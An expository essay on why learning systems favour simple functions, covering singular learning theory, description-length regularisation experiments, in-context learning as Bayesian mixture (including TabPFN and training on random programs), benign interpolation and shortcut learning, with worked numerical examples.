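Weight decay penalizes individual parameter settings, but a Bayesian learner assigns probability to whole regions of parameter space. In singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, the important property of a region is how many of its settings are almost as good as the best one.

The learning coefficient, λ, is defined at a parameter setting with the lowest expected loss in its neighbourhood. The volume of nearby settings whose expected loss is higher by less than ε shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. If there are two parameters and the extra loss is a² + b², the volume is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the extra loss is just a², then b can take any value, the volume is a strip of width 2√ε, and λ = 1/2. If it is a⁴, the strip is wider, at 2ε^(1/4), and λ = 1/4. A low coefficient means that many changes to the parameters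 have little or no effect on the loss.

After n examples, most of the posterior is on settings whose extra loss is below about 1/n, so the weight of a region includes a factor of about n^−λ. In bits, this is a penalty of λ log₂ n. An ordinary parameter adds 1/2 to λ and therefore ½ log₂ n bits to the penalty, the same number of bits that learning one probability with the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimate adds. If two regions fit equally well and have λ values of 10 and 12, the odds after 10,000 examples are about 100 million to 1 in favour of the first.

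A region with a low coefficient can also have the higher posterior probability for a while despite fitting worse. Suppose its loss per example is 0.001 higher than another region's, in natural logarithms, and its coefficient is lower by 5. After 10,000 examples, its worse fit has lowered its log posterior by 10 relative to the other region, and its lower coefficient has raised it by 46. After 100,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 58, so the posterior favors the region that fits better. Even an ideal Bayesian learner would therefore move from simpler solutions to more complicated ones as data accumulated.

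This sort of degeneracy is different from having a short description. Suppose the parameters are the probabilities that a machine misreads each bit of a 100-bit program, all are near 0, and any misreading spoils the output. The error in the output is then proportional to these probabilities. If the loss is the square of that error, each bit adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, for a total of 50. Now add 20 bits of code that run the program three times and return the majority answer. Misreading an original bit spoils the output only if at least two runs go wrong, so the error depends on the square of the probabilities and the loss on their fourth power. Each original bit now adds 1/4 and each new bit adds 1/2, so the longer program has a lower learning coefficient of 100 × 1/4 + 20 × 1/2 = 35.

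In this setting each bit adds at most 1/2 to the coefficient, so a short program always has a fairly low coefficient, though a long program can have one too. The coefficient also depends on the data, because a parameter that affects only inputs that never occur adds nothing to it. The theory describes Bayesian learning, whose relation to SGD is not well understood.

### Starting from a perfect solution

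If training favours simple and accurate functions, it should at least keep one that it already has. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) tested this by starting networks at perfect solutions. This avoids having to check every hypothesis to see which one a training objective ranks highest, which is impossible. *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, 2025) explains that a good objective should at least not favour leaving a known good solution for a worse one.

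The networks predicted the next symbol in strings from a formal language, a set of strings that follow exact rules. One language has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, another has matched brackets, and a third has sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". Each experiment began with a "golden" network whose predicted probabilities match the true ones.

Gradient descent moved away from the golden networks in all three languages where Abudy and colleagues could apply it. Without a penalty, the loss on test strings rose by at most 0.2% of the optimum. With a penalty on squared parameters, the final loss was between 0.3% and 4.4% above the optimum, and a penalty on absolute values gave similar results.

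The drift happens because strings never occur in a finite sample at exactly their true rates, so a network that matches the sample has a lower training loss than one that matches the language. The golden network is therefore not a minimum of the training loss. The penalties on parameter size add a second problem, because two of the three golden networks use parameters of 15 or more, and one parameter of 15 adds 225 to a sum of squares.

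Abudy and colleagues then compared these penalties with the number of bits needed to write down the network. They wrote each parameter as a fraction, so 0.02234 (1117/50,000) has a longer code than 1/10, although it is smaller. The objective is the network's code length plus its log loss on the training strings, also in bits. This objective changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimise it, and they instead used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. The table gives the percentage by which the final network's test loss exceeded the optimum when the search could change both the parameters and the connections.

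| Language | Description length | Absolute size | Squared size | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then equally many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Matched brackets, one kind | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched brackets, two kinds | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Simple English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The description-length penalty came closest to the optimum in every row. It also shortened some golden networks that Abudy and colleagues had built by hand. It cut the network for nested sums from 967 bits to 431 with almost no change in its predictions.

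However, the penalty did not always keep a perfect solution. For two kinds of bracket, the search replaced the golden network with one that was 252 bits shorter but whose loss on the training strings was 9 bits higher. This is an improvement under the objective, and reversing it would take about 29 times as much similar data. The exact percentages in the table also call for some caution, because many of the final networks gave a probability of 0 to something that did occur. This makes the loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced these zeros with 10^−10 to get a finite score.

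The researchers conclude that penalising description length selects perfect solutions whatever the optimisation method. Their evidence for this penalty comes only from evolutionary search, because they could not combine it with gradient descent. The experiments do show that low training loss and small parameters are not enough to make a perfect solution stable.

This is compatible with Musat's theorem. The parameters in his networks must be multiples of a fixed step, so a penalty on their size roughly counts the non-zero ones. If parameters can have any number of decimal places, a small one can hold a lot of information while adding little to the penalty. Musat's result also requires a penalty of the right strength, while Abudy and colleagues tried only one strength with gradient descent.

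### Local search and Bayesian updating

A more general objection applies to every comparison between SGD and a posterior. Bayes' rule weights each parameter setting by its prior and its fit, wherever it lies in parameter space. SGD makes small changes to one setting, so it can only reach solutions through gradual improvements. Even when two settings compute the same function, the settings near them can differ, so training may easily improve one and not the other.

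Learning a hidden parity shows the difference. Suppose each input has 50 binary features, and the answer is "yes" when an odd number of a particular 10 are 1. The learner doesn't know which 10. There are about 10 billion possible sets, but a little over 50 random examples are usually enough to find the right one by solving linear equations. A Bayesian learner with any reasonable prior on parities would also find it from a modest number of examples. But the parity of any other set of features, even one containing nine of the right ten, matches the answer on exactly half of all inputs. Finding some of the right features therefore doesn't reduce the loss, so gradient descent gets almost no signal about which features to use.

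One reply is that SGD's randomness lets it explore. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size, which first moves to a minimum of the loss and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the points it visits approximate the posterior, but only near that minimum.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) also gives a condition for sampling between minima. If the noise in its steps had the right strength, the same in all directions and at all points, SGD would in the long run end up near each minimum with probability proportional to the posterior weight around it. Networks with more parameters than data can violate this condition badly. In the two-parameter regression, every step is along the direction (1, 2), and the steps stop once the model fits the data, so noise never moves the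 model from one solution to another.

That regression also provides a better reply, because in it gradient descent sampled the posterior exactly without any such noise. All the variety came from the random starting points, and gradient descent could reach a solution from every one. Very wide networks behave somewhat like linear models during training, which may be why Mingard and colleagues found such close agreement. However, when they compared SGD with a mathematical model of gradient descent in infinitely wide networks, only 66% of the SGD runs produced functions that also appeared in samples from that model.

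The effect of local search therefore depends on the task. It can prevent a network from learning a hidden parity even when the data clearly identify it. But it helped in Pakman and colleagues' experiments on digits and clothing, where gradient descent found settings that predicted better than nearly all the others that fitted the training data. Designers can also change which functions gradient descent can find. If the training data for the parity problem include intermediate answers, such as the parity of the first two relevant features, then of the first three, each step is a small problem that gradient descent can solve.

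## A weighting rule learned from data

In the experiments so far, each network learned one function from one set of data. A network can instead train on millions of small problems, such as strings to continue or tables with a missing entry, drawn from many different sources. To predict well, it has to work out from the beginning of each problem which sources could have produced it. Researchers call this meta-learning, because the network learns from many problems how to learn a new one. Its parameters stop changing when training ends, but it still adapts to the examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. How it adapts depends on a prior, which can come from the training data.

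### Why log-loss training produces a Bayesian mixture

Suppose a program makes the training strings. For each string, it draws a hypothesis h with probability w(h), then draws a string x with the probability Pₕ(x) that h gives to it, and outputs x without revealing h. The string x therefore comes up with probability

M(x) = Σ w(h) Pₕ(x)

This is also the probability that a Bayesian mixture with the prior w gives to x. If some other predictor gives x the probability Q(x), its expected log loss is

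−Σ M(x) log Q(x) = −Σ M(x) log M(x) + Σ M(x) log(M(x)/Q(x))

where the sums run over all strings of a given length. The first term on the right is the same for every predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from M. It cannot be negative, because ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z. Setting z = Q(x)/M(x) and averaging over the strings gives Σ M(x) ln(Q(x)/M(x)) ≤ Σ Q(x) − Σ M(x) ≤ 0. The divergence is zero only if Q and M are the same, so the mixture has a lower expected log loss than any other predictor.

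For example, suppose that half of a million training strings contain only zeros and the other half come from tosses of a fair coin.

| Beginning | Strings that begin this way | Those that continue with another 0 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750,000 | 625,000 | 5/6 |
| 00 | 625,000 | 562,500 | 9/10 |
| 000 | 562,500 | 531,250 | 17/18 |

A network that learns these shares makes the same predictions as someone who knows both hypotheses and applies Bayes' rule. After three zeros, the posterior weight of "zeros for ever" is 8/9, so the probability of another zero is 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18.

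A short sampling program determines the prior, and training stores it in the network's parameters without giving the network the hypotheses or their weights. This helps because sampling from a prior is often easy even when summing over it is infeasible. With seven features, the exact sum for a grammar of formulas took 2^128 equations, but drawing one formula from the same grammar takes only a few random choices. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and each later prediction takes a single pass through the network.

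Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review this result in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* and state its two conditions: some setting of the network's parameters must compute the mixture, and training must find that setting. The result also doesn't determine how the network behaves on strings that the sampling program never produces, because predictions there do not affect the expected loss.

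### Training on the output of random programs

A universal machine fed random bits produces strings with the probabilities of the Solomonoff–Levin prior. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, therefore trained networks on the output of random programs. Some programs run forever, so the researchers stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. Their programming language has seven instructions, such as moving along a tape, adding one to the number there, or copying that number to the output. Any sequence of instructions is a valid program, because the machine skips unmatched brackets.

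Most random programs do nothing interesting, but making some instructions more likely than others produced 137 times as many interesting programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, sampling instructions unevenly still gives the Solomonoff–Levin prior of some universal machine.

They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes. Four were recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal memory. One of these was an LSTM, a widely used type, and two had an extra stack or tape for storing symbols. The fifth kind was a transformer.

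Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for random programs, so the most informative test used a different source. Grau-Moya and colleagues drew random context trees with memories of up to 24 symbols and trained networks on strings from them. Context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture for such strings. On 6,000 new strings of 256 symbols, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM had about the same average regret as context tree weighting, while smaller networks of every kind did worse. By the formula above, a predictor can match the mixture's expected log loss only by making the same predictions on the strings that the source produces, so this is strong evidence that the two largest networks had acquired the prior over trees.

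For random programs, Grau-Moya and colleagues could only calculate an upper limit on the ideal log loss. They took the program that had produced a string, removed any useless instructions, and used minus the logarithm of the shortened program's prior probability as the limit. All the networks did better than this limit without seeing the program. But the ideal mixture also does better by an unknown amount, because it adds up the weights of all programs that produce the string, so the result does not show how close the networks came to the ideal. Larger networks generally had lower regret, and regret was higher on strings from longer programs.

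Networks trained on random programs also did better than chance on some other tasks. The transformers became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string, and the LSTMs improved most on strings from context trees. The baseline was a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability, so the results show that the networks learned something useful from random programs, but not that random programs are better training data than other strings.

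*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that the networks' ability to find program-like patterns comes from the program generator, not the training objective. The objection is correct and follows from the derivation, because log-loss training reproduces whatever prior the data came from. If the strings had been coin tosses, the same networks would have learned to predict coin tosses.

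A network trained this way also has to learn which prior over programs the generator uses. The ideal way to do this is to keep a mixture over possible priors, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes. That mixture is as uncomputable as the Solomonoff–Levin prior.

### Small average errors and rare patterns

Real networks only approximate the mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies how much this matters. Let η be the number of bits by which a network's expected log loss on a whole string exceeds the mixture's.

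In the worst case, a predictor with a tiny η can still fail badly on one pattern. Suppose a fixed pattern has a weight of 2^−20, about one in a million, and that after a while almost no other hypothesis produces the same string. We then replace the mixture's next N predictions on this pattern with coin tosses and leave its other predictions unchanged. Only about one string in a million reaches the changed predictions, and each changed prediction adds at most one bit of loss, so η is at most about N/1,000,000. With η = 0.01, N can be more than 10,000. The mixture loses at most 20 bits on this pattern, while the changed predictor loses more than 10,000.

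Approximation barely raises the average error over all patterns, weighted by the prior. Li and Teng measure error as the total squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, and prove that approximation raises this average by at most η ln 2, or 0.007 here. A network can therefore do very well on a benchmark that averages over many tasks and still fail completely on a rare task.

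They also cover cases in between. Suppose the test tasks come in new proportions, but no task is more than C times as common as in training. Compared with the ideal predictor for the new proportions, the network's extra squared error is at most

ln 2 × (√(log₂ C) + √(Cη))²

With η = 0.01, the formula gives 3.2 for C = 10 and about 7,900 for C = 2^20. This gives designers a reason to add examples of rare but important tasks. If a family of tasks makes up a tenth of the training strings, C is at most 10 for that family, however rare it was before.

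The guarantee also depends on the choice of universal machine. If complexities on two machines differ by up to 20 bits, C can be as large as 4^20, or about a trillion. A network trained on one machine's programs then has almost no guarantee under the other machine's prior, unless η is extremely small. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they checked and revised.

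### Tables generated by small causal models

Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced prior-data fitted networks in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2022). These networks train on artificial data sets drawn from a chosen prior, then make predictions on real data. The best known is TabPFN, which predicts missing entries in tables, such as whether a patient has a disease, from the patient's test results and other patients' records.

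The prior is a program that generates tables. It first samples a causal model, a set of variables with arrows showing which affect which. It assigns each arrow a randomly chosen function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree. The program then feeds random numbers through the model once for each row. It uses some of the variables as the visible columns and another as the target. The program samples simple models more often than complicated ones, so the prior favors simple causal explanations.

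TabPFN takes the whole table as input, including the rows with known answers and the row to predict. It then gives a probability for each possible answer in a single pass through the network, without training on the new table. This is the "fep" calculation on a much larger scale, except that nobody lists the possible meanings.

In January 2025, Hollmann and colleagues published a version of TabPFN in *Nature* that was trained on about 130 million artificial tables. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, in 2.8 seconds it outperformed a combination of the strongest earlier classification methods tuned for four hours. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. Its developers compared it with XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, using the default settings for both. They report that TabPFN-2.5 won on all classification tables with up to 10,000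 rows and on 87% of larger ones.

These results show that a prior written as a sampling program can be very useful on real data, but we can't tell from them how much of TabPFN's success comes from preferring simple causal models, because it differs from its rivals in many other ways. A direct test would be to train a second network on tables from a program that favours complicated models, keeping everything else the same.

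### Choosing between a simple and a complex explanation

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with simpler data in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. They trained transformers on strings, half from order-1 chains and half from order-3 chains. In an order-1 chain, the probabilities for each symbol depend only on the symbol before it, and in an order-3 chain they depend on the last three symbols. Every string came from a chain with new random probabilities.

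Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two earlier symbols make no difference, so the order-3 explanation always fits at least as well. The trained network still picked the correct order. On new order-1 strings, its predictions matched how often each symbol had followed the most recent one, and on order-3 strings, how often each had followed the last three.

Deora and colleagues explain this by the Bayesian mixture. The two kinds of source have equal weight, so the simpler kind has the same advantage that the fair coin had over a coin of unknown bias. With three symbols, an order-1 chain has six free probabilities and an order-3 chain has 54. Each free probability adds about ½ log₂ T bits to the encoding of a string of T symbols. If the source has order 3, the order-3 chain's better fit saves a number of bits that grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds the bits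 added by its extra probabilities.

As a control, Deora and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on order-3 chains alone, then gave it order-1 strings. It still used the last three symbols and showed no preference for the simpler explanation. Transformers trained only on order-2 chains likewise used the last two symbols. The architecture and training method were the same, so the preference seen earlier must have come from the mixture of training tasks. Transformers may still have a simplicity bias of their own, but any such bias was too weak to produce the preference here.

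Similar experiments with linear regression gave the same result. The answer was a weighted sum of 20 numbers, but in half of the training problems only the first ten numbers mattered. Given between 10 and 19 examples from one of these simpler problems, a solution that uses ten numbers and one that uses all 20 can both fit perfectly. The network's predictions were closer to those of the ten-number solution. Networks trained only on the complex problems also showed no such preference here.

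### What next-item prediction rewards

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) gives a more general argument that in-context learning favours simple models. If each new item is predicted by a model fitted to the earlier ones, the sum of the log losses is the length of a compressed copy of the data, called the prequential code length. Language models are trained to minimise this sum. A learner keeps the sum small by predicting well after only a few examples, and Elmoznino and colleagues argue that it can do so only by fitting simple models.

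They tested the argument with two networks that had the same architecture and training problems. One learned to predict the answer for a new input, as usual, and the other for an input already among its examples. Both had to compress the examples into a short list of numbers, so that the second network could not just look up the answer.

After training, the usual network made smaller errors on new inputs than the other network when they had few examples, and the two did equally well when they had many. Given 15 noisy points from a straight line or a cubic curve, the other network used higher powers to fit the noise, while the usual network stayed closer to the true curve. This comparison isolates the effect of training a network to predict new items instead of old ones.

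But by the derivation above, predicting new items favours whatever was common among the training tasks, rather than short descriptions in general. In these experiments, those tasks were fairly simple functions. In Deora and colleagues' control, next-item training on complex tasks alone left no preference for simpler ones.

Elmoznino and colleagues also trained ordinary networks by SGD on each new problem, starting from random parameters. In-context learning did better with few examples. This comparison favours the in-context learner, because it had already been trained on many problems of the same type. In one experiment, for example, the answers were always a noisy linear function of three numbers. The in-context learner had learned this during its earlier training, while the SGD network had to learn it from the new problem's examples. The SGD network's larger errors therefore do not show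 that SGD has a weaker simplicity bias.

With many examples, SGD caught up, and SGD did better on problems based on the code-breaking game Mastermind. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that a single pass through a network is too little computation to fit a hard problem, whereas SGD can run for as long as needed.

### Untrained and pretrained language models

Language models train on text that people wrote, so nobody knows the prior behind their data. Researchers can still measure which sequences the models favour before and after pretraining.

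Goldblum and colleagues compared pretrained GPT-2, GPT-2 with random parameters, and a uniform sampler, which gives every sequence the same probability, on sequences of ten binary digits. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Only four of the 1,024 sequences have complexity 1 or 2, so the uniform sampler produces one of them once in 256 draws on average.

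The untrained model gave simpler sequences exponentially higher probabilities, and this preference was even stronger in the pretrained model. Both models have the same architecture, so the difference between them is due to pretraining. The untrained model's preference is due to the architecture and the distribution of its random parameters, as in the experiments with seven-input networks. However, this measure of complexity only detects repetition, which is common in text, so the result does not show that pretraining strengthens a preference for other kinds of short programs.

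In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested a wider range of patterns. They generated sequences with formulas built from the number 2, the position i in the sequence, addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15, ... They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave sequences probabilities that fell exponentially with this complexity. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did.

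This looks like a description-length prior, but the experiment did not include an untrained version of GPT-3, so it cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of architecture. The result could also reflect familiarity with particular sequences rather than a general preference for short formulas, since sequences such as the square numbers presumably appear often in the training text.

Deora and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 tends to use simpler rules to label inputs. Each input was a string of five to seven bits. The simple rule copied the first bit, and the complex rule took the majority of three other bits. When the examples fitted both rules, GPT-4 usually followed the simple one on a new input where the rules gave different labels. When the examples fitted only the complex rule, its answers matched that rule more often.

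The preference could come from pretraining, from the architecture, or from the special position of the first bit. The test used only one pair of rules, so it is weak evidence for a general preference.

### Outside the training distribution

A learned predictor can fail when only the length of the strings changes. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks on strings of up to 256 symbols and then tested them on strings of 1,024. The LSTMs still predicted well on strings from context trees, but the transformers did not. The researchers attribute this mainly to how transformers represent each symbol's position. Context tree weighting has no such limit, because its recursion is the same at every length. Two predictors can therefore agree almost perfectly on the training distribution but follow different rules elsewhere.

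New types of data cause similar problems. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (2025), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound. The networks were good at compressing the types of data they had trained on, and one network could learn several types. But they usually did poorly on other types, whereas much larger models trained on text can also compress images and sound.

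Large models do not always succeed on new tasks either. Elmoznino and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of their Mastermind problems and some solved examples. GPT-4 did far worse than small networks trained on such problems, and worse than a baseline that ignored the guesses and predicted from how often each answer had occurred.

Genewein and colleagues point out that no prompt, however long or well chosen, can make a Bayesian predictor adopt a hypothesis to which its prior gives zero weight. Prompting may also fail to produce a combination of hypotheses that do have weight. Suppose a predictor has trained on coins of every bias, and we want it to expect a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal probability. Any long series of tosses concentrates the predictor's weight around a single bias, so no series leaves it evenly divided between these two.

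Language models also depart from Bayesian prediction in ways that a different prior would not explain. In the example with zeros and coin tosses, the probability that the next symbol is a 0 after one 0 is 5/6. If the next symbol is a 0, the probability of a 0 after that rises to 9/10, and if it is a 1, the probability falls to 1/2. Weighted by the probability of each symbol, the average is still 5/6 × 9/10 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 5/6. A Bayesian predictor's probabilities must stay the same on average in this way whenever the order of the examples does not matter. Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues tested several language models and found that the models systematically violate this property.

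Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network. That is true, but the theory therefore cannot predict how a particular language model will behave unless someone measures how far the model is from that ideal.

Some departures from the theory are useful. If a network trains on a fixed list of regression problems, the mixture with the lowest expected loss gives weight only to the problems on the list. Raventós and colleagues found that when the list was varied enough, networks behaved as if they had a more even prior over all such problems. They were no longer optimal for the training list, but they could solve problems that were not on it. The training data alone do not explain this prior, so the architecture or training procedure must have contributed to it.

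## When the bias helps and when it misleads

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on photographs whose labels they had replaced with random ones, and the networks fitted almost all of them. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also labelled new photographs well. A network that can fit random labels should also be able to fit the true ones in many ways that fail on new photographs, so its success needs an explanation. The most common explanation is that networks are biased toward simple functions.

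### Why the classical theory does not explain it

In the classical theory, training error is a reliable guide to true error if the learner chooses from a class of functions that can fit only a limited variety of labellings. The functions a large network can compute are too varied to meet this condition. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that the functions SGD can reach are also too varied. Otherwise, SGD would have failed to fit the random labels in the experiment.

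A training set of 50,000 photographs in ten classes has 10^50,000 possible labellings. If SGD can fit any of them, it can reach at least that many functions. With equal weight on each of these functions, the earlier error bound allows the true error to exceed the training error by up to 1.07. An error rate can't be above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common aids to generalisation: weight decay, dropout (which disables random units during training) and data augmentation (which adds altered copies of the images). The networks then did only slightly worse on new photographs, so these aids are not the main reason the networks generalise.

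The problem is worse when some labels are wrong. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, in both the training data and new cases. A network that fits every training label has a training error of zero, but it will disagree with at least 10% of new labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the difference between the two errors never falls below 10 percentage points, however many examples there are. A theorem that guarantees a shrinking difference cannot apply to such a network. Yet networks that fit noisy data perfectly sometimes predict almost as well as possible, which researchers call benign interpolation.

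In 2019 Belkin and colleagues reported a related pattern called double descent. As they enlarged a model, its error on new cases first fell and then rose, as classical theory suggests. The error peaked when the model was just large enough to fit all the training data, then fell again as the model grew further.

The earlier regression example suggests how extra parameters can help. A model that uses only x₁ needs a parameter of 5 to fit the data, while a model that uses both features can fit it with parameters of 1 and 2, which have a smaller norm. In general, a larger space of functions contains every solution in a smaller one, and often some with a smaller norm. If solutions with small norms tend to predict well, a larger model can predict better.

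### A flexible model that prefers simple fits

Wilson's answer to the puzzle requires only a flexible hypothesis space, a loss that penalizes poor fit, and a preference for simpler hypotheses among those that fit. A learner for the mushroom problem shows how these combine. It gives half its weight to rules, in proportion to 2^−L for a rule of L bits, and divides the other half equally among all 2^128 labellings.

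If an expert's 64 labels follow a 20-bit rule, that rule starts with a weight of 2^−21 and keeps all of it because it fits every label. The 2^64 labellings in the other half that also fit have a total weight of 2^−65. The odds in favour of the rule are therefore about 18 trillion (2^44) to 1, so the learner predicts the other 64 kinds well. If the 64 labels are random, the chance that any rule of 40 bits or fewer fits them is below one in 16 million. Like Zhang and colleagues' networks, the learner can still fit random labels, using a labelling from the other half, but it cannot predict the other 64.

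Wilson and Izmailov reproduced the random-label results in 2020 with Gaussian processes, which can also fit any data but favour smooth functions. The puzzle is therefore not unique to neural networks.

Noisy labels need a further explanation because no simple rule fits them. In 2021 Bartlett and colleagues analysed linear models and some simplified networks whose solutions are the sum of a simple part and a spiky part. The simple part makes the predictions. The spiky part corrects the output at the training points and has little effect elsewhere. For example, a network can memorise 100 wrongly labelled training photographs and still follow the simple rule on nearly every new photograph.

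### The explanatory gap

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this account uses the word "simple" in a new sense. Here an individual function is simple if, for example, it has a small norm or a short program. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of functions, and do not assume that simple functions are more often true. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good predictions. They argue that calling this property "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor.

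They also argue that the simplicity of an individual function depends on the language used to describe it, while the capacity of a class of functions does not. Their example is the set of curves sin(αx), which has one adjustable number, α. Each curve seems very simple. But any number of points can be chosen so that, for every pattern of positive and negative values at those points, some α gives a curve with that pattern. The class therefore has unlimited capacity in the classical sense.

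The description-length error bound limits a hypothesis's true error using its training error and the length of its code, but whether that limit is useful depends on the labels. If a network trained on the true labels of the 50,000 photographs compresses to 10,000 bits, the bound puts its true error at most 26 percentage points above its training error, with a 5% chance of failure. A network with the same architecture that fits random labels will almost certainly need about 166,000 bits, since the labels alone contain that much information, and at that length the bound guarantees nothing.

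Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under a prior chosen in advance. They regard this compressibility as an assumption about the learning problem. But once someone has trained and compressed a network, they can measure its length instead of assuming it is short. The theorem then explains why that network's training error is a good guide to its true error, much as the classical theorems do for a small class.

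The theorem does not explain why hypotheses with short descriptions can fit real labels, or why training finds them. It holds for any code chosen in advance, so it does not favour hypotheses that are simple for people or networks.

The bound is also too loose to be useful when labels are noisy. If 10% of yes/no labels are wrong at random, a function that fits them all needs at least about 0.47 bits per label to record which ones are wrong. The bound then allows an error of 40% or more, however many examples there are. Discarding the memorised exceptions would compress the network, but the bound would then apply to a different function. So the bound can explain some successful networks, but not benign interpolation, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well. The best evidence for benign interpolation comes from linear models.

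### Whether the world or the data are simple

One way to close the gap is to claim that the world is simple. Eddy Keming Chen proposes that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and that inductive reasoning must start from some such principle. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this does little to explain the success of machine learning. The claim is very general, and if the main evidence for it is that machine learning succeeds, it cannot also explain that success.

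Another suggestion is that people make the data simple. They decide what to photograph, which categories to use and which examples to discard, and their choices may leave patterns, even unintended ones, that a computer can find. An image network receives only pixel colours, but someone has chosen ten categories that people can tell apart. This explanation fits curated photographs better than text from the internet, where people select much less.

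Sterkenburg and colleagues also consider explanations that each cover one type of data. For example, Batterman and Woodward argued in 2025 that photographs of the real world have characteristic statistics, including correlations among many pixels and patterns that repeat at different scales, and that deep networks are well suited to exploit them. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this approach a retreat because it gives up on finding one principle for all problems.

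Limiting the explanation to particular data seems worthwhile, because claims about particular data can be tested. For example, Goldblum and colleagues could have failed to compress real labels, and for a few of their data tables compression saved little or nothing. The narrower explanation also predicts that networks will do badly on data that do not suit their bias.

### Shortcuts

A preference for simple functions can mislead a network when two features of the data both predict the label. If most training photographs of water birds show water in the background, the network can learn to classify the birds by the water, and will then misclassify a duck in a field. This is called shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not everywhere else.

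In 2020 Shah and colleagues tested how strong this tendency is by training networks on images that joined a handwritten digit and a photograph. Both pictures indicated the class, so a network could use either or both. The researchers then tested the networks with one picture made random. If accuracy falls to chance when the digit is random, the network has learned nothing useful from the photograph. They found that networks could rely entirely on the digit, the simpler of the two.

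In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with ten classes. Their ReLU network relied on the digits, and when only the photographs were informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. Nothing in the training data indicated which picture the designers cared about, so the network's bias determined which one it used.

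### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that networks choose features roughly as an ideal compressor would. To send someone the labels of N images, a compressor first describes a model and then uses it to encode the labels. The expected total is

L + N × (average log loss per label)

where L is the length of the model's description in bits. The first term is fixed and the second grows with N, so a complicated but accurate model becomes worthwhile once there are enough images.

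Suppose the task is to tell whether a coloured digit is 5 or more. The colour predicts the label about three-quarters of the time, which costs 0.8 bits per label, and a model that uses it takes 100 bits to describe. The shape predicts the label 85% of the time, because some labels are wrong. This costs 0.6 bits per label, and the model takes 1,000 bits. Each image also has a small watermark that shows which of two sources it came from. Colours have opposite meanings in the two sources, so colour and watermark together give the label exactly. But the model must memorise many watermarks, which takes 10,000 bits. If we ignore other combinations of features, the totals are:

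| Images | Colour | Shape | Colour and watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 bits | 1,600 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 8,100 bits | 7,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 100,000 | 80,100 bits | 61,000 bits | 10,000 bits |

The best model uses colour below 4,500 images, shape from 4,500 to 15,000, and colour with watermarks above that. Only shape would still work on images from a new source. More data therefore helps until shape is worth learning, but does harm once there is enough to make memorising watermarks worthwhile. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can sometimes keep a network using the more reliable feature.

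They tested the two changes separately, using small ReLU networks and images of this kind. In one experiment, the colour agreed with the label 75% of the time and the shape always did. In another, 15% of the labels disagreed with the shape, colour alone was useless, and each source had 50 watermarks. To find which feature a network used, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

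The theory also needs a description length for each model. Marty and colleagues estimated it by scrambling all the other features and training networks on larger and larger samples. At each stage, they measured how much worse the network predicted the next images than the final network did, then added up the differences. A feature is simple by this measure if networks need few examples to learn it.

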